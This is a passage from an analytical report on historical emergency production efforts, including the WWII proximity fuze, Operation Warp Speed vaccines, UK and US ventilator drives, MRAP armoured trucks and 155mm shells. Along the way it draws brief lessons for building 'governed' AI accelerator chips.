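Tuve had set five companies to work on rugged tubes between 1940 and 1942. In a 1944 letter reproduced in *APL and the VT Fuze*, he wrote that all five designs survived being fired from guns and worked in fuzes, but only one company could make good tubes in the quantities he needed. One never got past laboratory production, despite two years of expensive pilot lines. Another had been making rugged tubes since early 1941 but never exceeded 4,000 a day, and a third could not exceed 20,000 a day. A fourth made two million tubes of such uneven quality that production stopped. The fifth was making 260,000 a day. According to Howeth, only Sylvania combined quality with quantity.

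Section T could not have used the firing tests to choose among the five tube designs, because all of them passed. Backing several firms at once therefore helped the fuze programme more than developing the B-32 alongside the B-29 helped the bomber programme. All five tubes served the same purpose, so when four firms fell short, the programme could expand the fifth firm's production without redesigning the rest of the fuze.

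The Navy sent the first 5,000 proximity-fuzed shells to the Pacific in November 1942. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber with one of them, 29 months after Section T began work. Crosley was making about 500 fuzes a day in autumn 1942. By the end of 1943 manufacturers had produced at least 1.29 million, and in the last months of the war five assembly companies with more than 2,000 suppliers were making about 70,000 a day. The price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

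Most of the 29 months went into engineering rather than the basic idea. A separate team at the National Bureau of Standards, working on fuzes for bombs and rockets, demonstrated the radio principle in February 1941. *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, from the bureau's successor, NIST, describes the long work still needed on safety, reliability, ease of manufacture and shelf life.

### Keeping the fuze out of enemy hands

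An enemy who recovered an unexploded shell could copy the fuze or learn to jam it, so the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, banned the fuze anywhere a dud might fall into enemy hands. Ships could fire it at aircraft over water, but armies could not use it on land. Planners also held it back from the Atlantic and Mediterranean about six months longer than from the Pacific, because they thought Germany was more likely than Japan to detect its radio signals.

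The Chiefs first relaxed the ban in the summer of 1944, when German V-1 flying bombs began to hit London. Gunners moved to the Channel coast, where they could fire over the sea. In the first week of the attacks, the defenders destroyed 24% of the flying bombs they engaged, and in the last month they destroyed 79%. Much of the improvement came from the fuze, though moving the guns must have helped. The fuze was not released for general use until December 1944, when Allied artillery used it against German troops in the Battle of the Bulge.

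A version small enough for Army guns went into production in September 1943. So for 15 months an official decision, not a shortage of fuzes, kept this version off European battlefields. Governments could not keep governed accelerators out of an adversary's hands in this way, because the owner trying to defeat the mechanism would have the chip from the first day.

### Daily tests and test flights

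Engineers could learn from a failed fuze without anyone being hurt. They could test a tube, a battery or a switch separately, change it and fire it again. They could also fire enough shells to calculate a success rate, which let the Navy decide whether 52% was acceptable. Boeing, by contrast, had three B-29 prototypes. The first made 22 flights in its first 14 weeks. The second crashed, killing 31 people and setting the programme back by months.

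Some of the bomber's faults appeared only when its parts worked together. Engine temperature depended on airflow through the engine casing, the climb after take-off and the weather, and crews first experienced India's heat when they flew there. Mechanics later found that smaller cooling flaps helped, and pilots learned to pick up speed before climbing, remedies that would not have been obvious from running an engine on a stand.

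The aircraft's size is only part of the explanation. Engineers could have tested the B-29's most dangerous component, the R-3350 engine, much as Section T tested its tubes. Curtiss-Wright could have run the engine on test stands for years before Boeing had a wing to mount it on, and such testing ought to reveal defects like faulty valves.

An AI accelerator is small, like the fuze, but each revision of the chip takes months to make. Engineers could test its firmware far more often. While the chip was still in production, they could let outside experts attack a licence check, fix the flaws and invite another attack. They could also test a tamper-resistant casing on dummy chips long before the real ones arrived.

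## Covid-19: vaccines under Operation Warp Speed and emergency ventilators

In 2020 the United States ran a crash programme for vaccines called Operation Warp Speed. The United States and Britain also asked carmakers and other manufacturers to help speed up production of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. A vaccine is not hardware, but it goes through similar stages, including a demanding qualification test (a large trial on volunteers) and a difficult production ramp.

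### From genetic sequence to authorisation

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Eleven months later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, set by a mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
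|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Pfizer and Moderna start their large trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first efficacy results | 303 |
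| 20 November | Pfizer applies for authorisation | 314 |
| 11 December | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December | FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Pfizer developed its vaccine with BioNTech, a German company. Moderna was a young American company that had never had a product approved. Both companies' vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the virus uses to enter human cells. The patient's cells make the spike for a while, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

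Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), began two months after the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine. It therefore covers only the last seven of the eleven months, although HHS had started funding some of the companies in March and April.

### Overlapping the stages

Vaccine trials have three phases. Phase 1 usually tests safety on fewer than 100 healthy people, phase 2 enrols up to several hundred, and phase 3 is much larger and measures whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies normally stop between phases to study the results, partly because each phase costs more than the last and they don't want to pay for a large trial of a vaccine that is already failing.

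In 2020 vaccine companies shortened the pauses between trial phases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed all six companies in the programme for its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). One said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. All six still ran the early phases, first collecting safety and immune-response data from a small group.

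At least half of the companies also began testing on people before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One had already done more than ten animal toxicology studies on its technology and decided it did not need separate ones for its Covid-19 vaccine. To save time, another company chose a dose that people tolerated and that seemed likely to work, instead of finding the smallest effective dose. It knew that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary.

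The most expensive overlap was at-risk manufacturing. GAO found that by January 2021 five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production, although the FDA had authorised only two of the vaccines. Because Pfizer already had doses in stock, Americans began receiving injections on 14 December 2020, three days after the first authorisation.

### Six contracts and three kinds of vaccine

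Between March and November 2020, the government awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for developing the six vaccines and for their first 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The table shows the first production order placed with each company, each for 100 million doses.

| Company | Type of vaccine | First order | Position on 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December |
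| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised 18 December |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorised 27 February |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Not authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Not authorised |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Not authorised, phase 3 not started |

A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry the genetic code for the spike into cells, while a protein vaccine contains the spike itself. Officials chose different types so that a problem with one would not stop the programme. According to GAO, only the protein type, of the three, had a record in licensed vaccines. Both protein vaccines were still unauthorised at the end of March 2021, so backing only that type would have left the government without a vaccine that winter.

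Backing several designs therefore saved time here, whereas the B-32 bomber, developed in case the B-29 failed, arrived too late to be much use. But all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same spike protein, just as both bombers used the same troublesome engine. If the spike had been a poor target, all six would probably have failed.

The contracts split the financial risk in different ways. Pfizer took no federal money for development, and the government would pay $19.50 a dose only after authorisation and delivery, so Pfizer stood to lose most if the vaccine failed. In April, Moderna received $430 million for trials and other development. Its later production contract paid for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised the vaccine. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus if authorisation came by the end of January 2021, which was worth $300 million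 on 100 million doses. The other four companies also received milestone payments.

The first vaccine authorised, Pfizer's, received no federal development money, so the programme's subsidies cannot explain all of the speed. A guaranteed buyer presumably mattered to Pfizer too.

In five of the six contracts, all except Pfizer's, the Defense Department obtained the right to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the developer abandoned it. Officials told GAO that the right might not be worth using, because teaching a new manufacturer the process could take longer than buying more doses from a competitor.

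### Priority for supplies

Vaccine factories needed chemicals, disposable reactor bags, glass vials and other supplies that were in demand worldwide. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings, which move an order ahead of a supplier's other customers, on 18 supply contracts. GAO reports that all six vaccines eventually had priority ratings, and the companies generally found that the ratings helped keep supplies coming.

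Rated orders also hurt other patients. By spring 2021 officials were reporting that the orders had begun to make it harder for makers of other life-saving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine to get supplies. Janssen said that the ratings might also encourage companies to stockpile supplies they feared losing. Global demand may also have contributed to the shortages. HHS replied that it was the main cause, since manufacturers were trying to make vaccine for more than seven billion people with the existing factories.

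The government also sped up visas for foreign technicians who came to install equipment, had the Army Corps of Engineers oversee factory extensions, and asked for 16 Defense Department staff to fill quality-control jobs at two plants.

### Why the large trials took four months

The companies did not give up large randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo. The researchers then wait for participants to catch the disease in everyday life and compare the two groups:

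efficacy = 1 − (infection rate in the vaccine group ÷ infection rate in the placebo group)

| Trial | Participants | Cases on placebo | Cases on vaccine | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | about 43,500 | 162 | 8 | about 95% |
| Moderna | about 30,400 | 185 | 11 | about 94% |

The groups in each trial were almost equal in size, so a calculation from the case counts alone closely approximates efficacy. For example, 1 − 8/162 is 95%.

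The wait depends on how fast the disease is spreading. Ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people, it is roughly:

months needed = cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share infected each month)

Suppose a trial needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo. If 0.2% of them fall ill each month, that gives 40 cases a month, and the trial takes four months. It would take one month if the infection rate were four times as high, and more than three years if it were a tenth as high. The severe American outbreak in the autumn of 2020 therefore sped up the vaccine trials. A few years earlier, a Zika vaccine trial could not measure efficacy because the epidemic faded.

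Money can shorten this wait, because doubling the number of volunteers halves it, but money can't shorten the safety follow-up. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after the second. That adds up to almost three months, not counting recruitment. Pfizer applied less than four months after starting the large trial, so it could have saved little more time. When it announced its first results on 9 November, it was still waiting for enough follow-up data to apply.

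Some scientists proposed a faster method called a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. This would have removed the wait for natural infections, but researchers would still have had to monitor a large group for side effects. The companies did not use human challenge trials to get their vaccines authorised. Paying experts to attack a governed accelerator would play a similar role to a challenge trial.

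The FDA did accept less evidence than usual on safety. Companies seeking a full licence typically supply at least six months of safety data on everyone in the study, according to GAO. The FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, and the trials continued after authorisation.

Some side effects were too rare for the trials to find. Early monitoring found about 11 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 22,000 people who received it in the trial would most likely have had no cases. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. In April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. Finding these problems took millions of recipients, so following the same volunteers for another year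 would probably have revealed neither.

### The research before 2020

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because scientists had already solved three problems.

One problem was how to get mRNA into cells. The body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection and quickly destroys it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that changing one of RNA's chemical building blocks made it much less likely to trigger an immune response. Other researchers spent years developing lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into the cell. The government paid for some of the later development, including an award to Moderna of up to $24.6 million from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in October 2013 for work on its mRNA technology, according to GAO.

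Two coronaviruses related to the Covid-19 virus had already led to deadly outbreaks, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. Research on them had pointed to the spike protein as the best target for a vaccine.

The remaining difficulty was the spike protein itself, which is unstable and changes shape when it fuses with a cell. Antibodies against the later shape give poorer protection. In 2017, scientists working on MERS reported that replacing two of the protein's amino acids with proline, a stiffer one, held it in its original shape. Pfizer, Moderna, Janssen and Novavax all used this method in their Covid-19 vaccines.

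How fast the vaccine looks depends on which of these events starts the clock.

| Starting point | Time to first authorisation |
|---|---|
| Start of the large trials, July 2020 | 4½ months |
| Launch of Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | 7 months |
| Publication of the sequence, January 2020 | 11 months |
| Publication of the stabilised MERS spike, 2017 | more than 3 years |
| Pentagon grant to Moderna, October 2013 | 7 years |
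| Modified mRNA, 2005 | 15 years |

Eleven months is the right figure for how quickly an emergency effort can produce a vaccine when the research is already finished. It is a much less reliable guide if the next pandemic comes from a virus that nobody has studied, or one whose weak point is harder to find.

### Doses promised and doses delivered

After authorisation, vaccines still had to be produced, distributed and administered. Operation Warp Speed's public goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. In late 2020 officials spoke of about 40 million doses by the end of December, enough for 20 million people. By then the government had distributed only about 12 million, and clinics had given about 3 million. According to GAO, companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, or 21% of the 300 million.

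Output rose from an average of 8 million doses a week between December and mid-February to 24 million a week between late February and the end of March, according to GAO. The total reached 226 million on 29 March. At the later weekly rate, it would have passed 300 million around 20 April, 15 months after scientists published the sequence and 11 months after the programme began. These intervals are closer to a true lead time than the time to first authorisation.

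Vaccine production normally builds up gradually. Vaccine makers produce the active ingredient in bulk and then seal it into sterile vials, and the industry had too few factories for sealing vials. Experienced managers were also scarce, and one plant struggled to fill its middle and senior posts.

Distribution had received less attention. States often did not know how many doses were coming or when, so they could not book staff and halls for vaccination clinics. By the time vaccinations began, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had made about $340 million available to state and local authorities to prepare, including $140 million due the day after the first injections. The government had meanwhile committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

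### Contamination at the Emergent plant

After vaccine arrived too late for many people in the 2009 flu pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services paid for three standby manufacturing sites to prepare for the next one. Contracts signed in 2012 required them to be able to make at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a new pandemic. One of the sites, Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, began making bulk vaccine for Janssen and AstraZeneca in 2020.

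The sites had trouble producing reliably at large scale. At Emergent, contamination between products led to the plant's eventual shutdown. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) reported that nearly 400 million doses were destroyed because the company failed to meet quality standards. That is more than all the vaccine released in the United States by the end of March 2021. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* assigns the entire loss to late 2020 and early 2021. Good Morning America, reporting on the same congressional investigation, says that Emergent discarded ingredients for 240 million doses in those months, so part of the loss may have come later. Emergent received warnings as early as April 2020 but left the problems uncorrected for months.

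GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains why a standby plant could be so unready. HHS distinguished between capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, and capability, meaning skilled workers, materials and quality control. It had paid for capacity, but in the years before the pandemic the sites mostly made small batches, because HHS had no dedicated money for regular orders and other manufacturers were reluctant to use the sites. An internal HHS review concluded that this lack of work had kept the sites from learning to produce quickly at scale.

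The Emergent case also shows that at-risk manufacturing can fail even when the vaccine works. Janssen's vaccine passed its tests, but the factory wasted vast quantities of it.

### Britain's Ventilator Challenge

At the beginning of March 2020, health officials in England estimated that in a bad scenario they might need 90,000 beds with mechanical ventilators. Hospitals had at most about 7,400 ventilators. The government began buying more abroad and, on 13 March, also started the Ventilator Challenge, an appeal to British industry to design and build them. It initially aimed for 30,000 machines in two weeks. According to a later note to ministers, this was never achievable and was meant to "wake up the industry".

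The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) covers both efforts. In mid-April, after demand had peaked, ministers adopted formal targets of 18,000 machines by the end of April and 30,000 by the end of June. The figures below are for the whole United Kingdom and include about 9,100 machines hospitals already had.

| Date in 2020 | Total available | From the Challenge | Newly bought | Target |
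|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April (first peak) | 10,900 | 200 | 400 | none yet |
| End of April | 11,500 | not given | not given | 18,000 |
| End of June | 24,000 | 12,300 | 2,600 | 30,000 |
| 3 August | 30,100 | 15,100 | 5,900 | 30,000, a month late |

Of the 15,100 Challenge machines, 14,900 came after the first peak. Hospitals coped because lockdown and other measures had kept demand far below the forecasts. On 14 April, English hospitals had 6,818 ventilator beds in operation, of which 2,938 were empty. Three weeks earlier, officials had thought hospitals might need 17,500 by then. Meg Hillier, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, told BBC News that the country was lucky the worst case had not come before the machines did. Her committee said the government had “lost a crucial month” in an “underprepared, slow” ventilator response, WiredGov reported. By mid-September the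 two programmes had sent only about 2,150 of their new machines to hospitals. The rest were in storage as a reserve.

The Challenge was still an impressive manufacturing effort. Its main product came from Penlon, a small Oxfordshire firm that normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. On 16 March Penlon offered the government a simplified version of its anaesthesia ventilator, and the government connected it with a consortium that included Ford, Airbus, Siemens and the McLaren racing team. The first machines left the factory four weeks later, on 13 April. By early July the consortium had made about 11,700, which would have taken Penlon about 20 years at its old rate.

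Each ventilator needed 582 different components. After the government agreed to pay for parts for up to 30,000 machines, the consortium identified the components with long lead times and ordered them early in large quantities. The consortium worked on the ventilator and its production process at the same time. Several factories built sub-assemblies, another firm assembled them, and Penlon did the final tests.

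Building ventilators at home was faster than buying them abroad, as the figures for the end of June show. Foreign suppliers usually made them to order and demanded payment in advance, and governments were outbidding one another. Britain paid about £9,000 each for 1,000 units of one Chinese model in late March and about £50,000 each for 2,700 more in early April, although the second price included transport. It also bought 750 ambulance ventilators that doctors then judged unsuitable for intensive care.

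The Challenge cost about £277 million. Of this, £150 million paid for machines, £14 million for running the programme, and £113 million for designs, parts and factory space that the government did not use. Even with all these costs included, each machine cost about £18,300, less than the £22,300 average for machines bought elsewhere.

The British medical regulator estimated that normal approval could take 18 to 24 months, but it gave Penlon's ventilator an exceptional-use authorisation within weeks. The government took on some of the liability for harm to patients because the ventilators had not gone through normal certification.

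### General Motors and Ford

HHS ordered ventilators under the Defense Production Act. On 8 April it ordered 30,000 from General Motors for $489 million, or about $16,300 each, with delivery by the end of August. GM had been working since March with Ventec, a small company near Seattle that already sold a portable ventilator. GM built a version of that ventilator at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The first machines reached hospitals in mid-April, and GM completed the order on time.

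On 16 April HHS ordered another 50,000 ventilators from General Electric for $336 million, or about $6,700 each. General Electric had licensed a much simpler machine, powered by gas pressure instead of electricity, from a Florida company that made about three a day. Ford produced it at a parts factory in Michigan. The contract called for all 50,000 by 13 July, but the partners finished around the end of August.

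As in Britain, the first wave peaked in April, so nearly all of the 80,000 machines arrived after the peak. Most went into the national stockpile. Their late arrival would have mattered less if a second wave had overwhelmed intensive-care wards, and both governments were paying partly to prepare for that possibility.

### Existing designs and new ones

Both American orders were for machines that another company had already designed and sold. The British programme is a better test because it paid for both existing and new designs. National Audit Office records list 17 participants that received support, of which eight started from an existing product and nine from a new design. The government ordered ventilators from Penlon, Smiths Medical and Breas Medical, all of which had started from an existing product.

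Draeger, a large German manufacturer, told the auditors that a sophisticated ventilator normally takes five to seven years to go from concept to sale. Teams working on new designs had less time than it seemed, because the requirements changed during the project. The first specification, published on 14 March, was for a very basic machine that could keep a patient alive in an emergency. As doctors learned more about the disease, they wanted machines that could support people for many days, cope with suction of fluid from the lungs and help patients start breathing on their own again. The final specification was published on 10 April, four weeks into the project.

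Officials believed that five of the ventilator designs they dropped could have won approval with more time, but by May the government no longer needed them. Three of the five were wholly new, including one from the vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson. Adapting an existing product did not guarantee success either. Three of the most expensive cancellations were of machines derived from existing ones, and together they cost the government about £54 million after it had recovered what it could.

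One design that the auditors classed as new did reach mass production. University College London and the Mercedes Formula One team made a breathing aid that pushes oxygen through a mask, and in April the health department ordered 10,000. The device was far simpler than a mechanical ventilator, and the engineers designed it by taking apart an older model whose patent had expired.

Penlon and its partners also saved time by making their product simpler than the original. Engineers adapting an AI chip into a governed accelerator would have to add a function, which is harder.

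## Emergency defence procurement: armoured vehicles and artillery shells

Penlon and its partners made an existing product in much larger numbers, and the Pentagon has tried to do the same this century with armoured trucks and artillery shells. It received more than 9,000 of the trucks in 16 months during 2007 and 2008. Since 2022 it has been trying to raise shell production sevenfold, but by mid-2026 output had less than tripled. A shell is much simpler than an armoured truck, so complexity cannot explain the difference.

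### Two years before the decision

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan relied heavily on improvised explosive devices, homemade bombs that they often buried in roads. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) attributes about 75% of casualties in the two wars to these bombs. American troops mostly travelled in Humvees, light vehicles with flat undersides that took the full force of a blast from below. A mine-resistant ambush protected vehicle, or MRAP, is a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides.

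On 17 February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles. Dennis Hejlik, the general who signed it, wrote that a solution was already commercially available, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study*. That June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the war zone with an armoured version, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). In August the Marines' development command stopped processing the MRAP request. The inspector general found that the armoured Humvee did not adequately protect its crew from bombs under the vehicle, and Stars and Stripes (2008) reported that such attacks were already increasing.

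Hejlik said in 2007 that he had meant the Marines to buy MRAPs within two to five years, not immediately. CBS News reported that the inspector general rejected this because the request described the vehicles as a top priority and urgently needed.

Commanders kept asking for better protection over the next 18 months. In late 2006 the Marine Corps ordered 280 vehicles from one company while it held a competition for the rest. Robert Gates, the new Defense Secretary, read about the vehicles and found that bureaucracy had blocked several attempts to buy more, according to Defense News' *30 Years*. In May 2007 he made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority.

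The delivery figures below come from GAO and cover all the armed services.

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marines in Iraq request 1,169 vehicles | 0 |
| August 2005 | Marine Corps stops processing the request | 6 |
| February 2007 | Navy official approves production; one maker delivers 10 vehicles | 24 |
| May 2007 | Gates gives the programme top priority | 27 |
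| September 2007 | 871 vehicles delivered in total | 31 |
| December 2007 | Monthly deliveries pass 1,000 | 34 |
| March 2008 | 6,997 delivered in total | 37 |
| May 2008 | 9,121 delivered in total | 39 |

By the end of October 2007 makers had delivered about 1,300 armoured vehicles, more than the Marines had first requested. That was 32 months after the request but only eight months after the Navy approved production, so three-quarters of the wait came before the approval.

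An approval in 2005 might have led to slower deliveries, because the Marines would have been ordering a modest number of trucks from a small industry, without the money and priority that Gates later secured. But the technology already existed, and even a slow start would probably have put a useful number of vehicles in Iraq before 2007.

### How the vehicles came so quickly

The Pentagon asked companies for vehicles they had already developed, and it kept its own requirements to a minimum. In early 2007 the Marine Corps signed contracts with nine makers. Each contract allowed it to order up to 4,100 vehicles a year without committing it to buy that many. It then ordered four vehicles from each maker for testing.

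One company could not deliver its four vehicles in time and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. It ordered 395 vehicles from five of the remaining seven companies, and placed larger orders as test results came in. Five companies eventually received almost all of the work, and four of them had long experience building military or commercial vehicles in large numbers.

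Testing and production of MRAPs overlapped, as they had for the B-29 bomber, but the Marine Corps first ran the tests that mattered most to soldiers' survival, which were also among the quickest. From March 2007, engineers checked whether the vehicles protected their crews from explosions and ran some basic driving tests. Later phases used stronger explosives and took each vehicle up to 12,000 miles. Troops began trials in simulated combat conditions in the last months of 2007, by which time the Pentagon had ordered thousands of MRAPs.

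The programme received a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. Officials expected shortages of armour steel and tyres. The Pentagon paid to expand production of both, and the Secretary of the Army waived a rule that restricted purchases of armour steel to American and Canadian mills. Some vehicle makers also spent their own money on steel, parts and new factory space before they had orders.

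Finished trucks still needed radios, navigation equipment and devices to defeat roadside bombs. A Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, installed them, so the makers did not have to wait for each service to choose its equipment. Installation was at first a bottleneck. The services and makers together required 27 different layouts, and in one maker's vehicles workers had to remove the radio rack, turn it 90 degrees and put it back. The first ten vehicles waited an average of two weeks for work to begin and then took another two weeks to finish. A year later the centre was processing 276 vehicles in a week, each in less than ten days on average, with the installation itself taking under two days. In April 2008 it finished 1,157 vehicles.

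Many contracts had set delivery dates at the end of the month, which sent trucks to Charleston in waves, so the programme office switched its main suppliers to weekly deliveries. By July 2008 about 6,600 MRAPs were in use, well below the 9,121 that makers had delivered by May.

In 2009, GAO called the MRAP acquisition approach successful and credited four decisions in particular: using only proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum, making companies compete, and leaving final integration to the government (quoted in SLDinfo, *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?*, 2009).

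### Cost and defects

By mid-2008 Congress had provided more than $22 billion for the programme. GAO gives an upper estimate of nearly $29 billion for development and production, or roughly $1.8 million for each of the 15,838 vehicles then planned. This excludes running costs. Buying a weapon typically accounts for only about 28% of its lifetime cost, and the Pentagon expected to keep its MRAPs for 15 years, much longer than it had first assumed.

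Most of the vehicles passed the first explosion tests, but every maker's vehicles had problems with reliability, handling and safety. The details were secret, but some problems were serious enough to make a vehicle unsuitable for certain missions. The Pentagon accepted 110 vehicles from two companies before tests revealed faults that ruled them out for combat, and it gave most of them to another agency. Any design change made during production could mean refitting thousands of vehicles already delivered.

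Buying from several companies at once created a longer-lasting problem. The Army was due to have more than 10,000 MRAPs of five makes, each with its own spare parts and repair procedures. The Pentagon originally planned to have the manufacturers maintain the vehicles, with one technician for every ten trucks, but decided this was impractical as the planned fleet grew.

Insurgents had responded to armoured Humvees with larger bombs and explosively formed penetrators, which fire a slug of metal through thick armour. Protecting an MRAP against these weapons required still more armour, and the extra weight risked making the vehicle worse in other ways. According to Defense News, later versions were lighter and easier to manoeuvre.

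### How many lives the vehicles saved

In a January 2008 study, Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, accused the Corps of gross mismanagement over the delay in supplying armoured vehicles. CBS News' *Did Armored Vehicle Delay Cost U.S. Lives?* reported the allegation that a wait of nearly two years had led to hundreds of combat casualties. The Marine Corps called the study a personal opinion at odds with the facts.

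The answer depends on how much safer an MRAP is than the armoured Humvee that Marines drove in the meantime. Pentagon officials later credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. Economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012. They found that armoured Humvees had reduced deaths in combat units, but that replacing them with much more expensive MRAPs brought no clear further reduction.

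Pentagon tests did confirm that the MRAP's hull protects its crew from the blasts it was designed for. Both findings could be true. Commanders may have sent their best-protected vehicles down the most dangerous roads, which would make MRAPs look less effective than they were, and insurgents could respond by using bigger bombs or attacking other targets. But most MRAPs reached Iraq as violence there was falling for other reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. The programme provides strong evidence of how fast industry can deliver, but much less of what the vehicles achieved.

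### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155 mm round is the standard ammunition for heavy howitzers in Western armies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine began using these rounds much faster than its allies could make them. By 2026, donations, sales and training had reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million rounds.

American factories were making about 14,000 155mm rounds a month when the expansion began. The Army first aimed for 80,000 a month by 2025, and the Pentagon raised the target to 100,000 by October 2025, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*.

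| Date | Rounds a month | Official forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | none yet |
| 2023 | more than 28,000 | 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | see below |

The 2023 figure and the forecast beside it come from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and those for 2025 come from Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. The apparent fall in 2026 may only reflect rounding or a different way of counting. An Army representative confirmed that the figure was still 36,000 in July 2026, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

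Artillery shell output more than doubled in roughly the first two years, then grew much more slowly. Lack of money was not the main reason for the slowdown. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026) in Stars and Stripes.

A complete round includes a steel body, an explosive filling, a fuze, a primer and a propelling charge, and these often come from different factories. Workers forge and machine the body in one plant, and other workers fill it with explosive in another. Monthly output can't exceed the capacity of the slowest step:

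finished rounds = the smallest of (bodies, explosive, filling capacity, propelling charges, fuzes, primers)

Doubling the capacity of every other step would therefore add nothing.

### A factory that made no usable shells

The biggest American shortage has been of steel shell bodies. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making them in the United States, mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The Army could have paid the company to copy Scranton's methods, but General Dynamics proposed a new factory in Mesquite, Texas, with machinery from Repkon, a Turkish firm that had never had a Pentagon contract. One of Repkon's machines shapes the metal by spinning and rolling it.

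Repkon's appeal was speed, because it had a complete production line available, while conventional equipment would have had to come piece by piece. But the company had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made of a different steel, and nobody had used it to make the newer M795 that the Army wanted. Repkon also would not let the Americans inspect lines already working for other customers. The Army awarded the first contract without competition in November 2022 and later ordered three lines instead of the one General Dynamics had proposed.

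The General Dynamics factory for artillery shell bodies opened in May 2024. Former workers told ProPublica that robots caught fire, that they had to hit presses with a sledgehammer, and that the rolling machine often cracked the steel. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and in August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. By March 2026 the plant had made no shell bodies that met the contract's specifications. The Army told ProPublica that it had paid $533 million. General Dynamics says ProPublica's account mischaracterises what happened.

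The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined how well the Pentagon had expanded production. Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026) quotes Army officials, who told the investigators that the plant had been a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity". The officials had expected adapting existing machinery to be faster than obtaining new equipment designed for the M795 shell.

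Mesquite was supposed to supply 30,000 shell bodies a month. General Dynamics now plans to invest $200 million of its own money and replace most of Repkon's equipment with conventional machines. Portal Obronny reports that the company is considering making only 20,000 a month, and that other American and Canadian suppliers may provide another 9,000, probably not until the end of 2028. The table adds these plans to the official estimate for the three older plants.

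| Source of bodies | Planned bodies a month | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Three older plants | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Mesquite, with new machinery | 20,000 | 91,000 |
| Other suppliers, by the end of 2028 | 9,000 | 100,000 |

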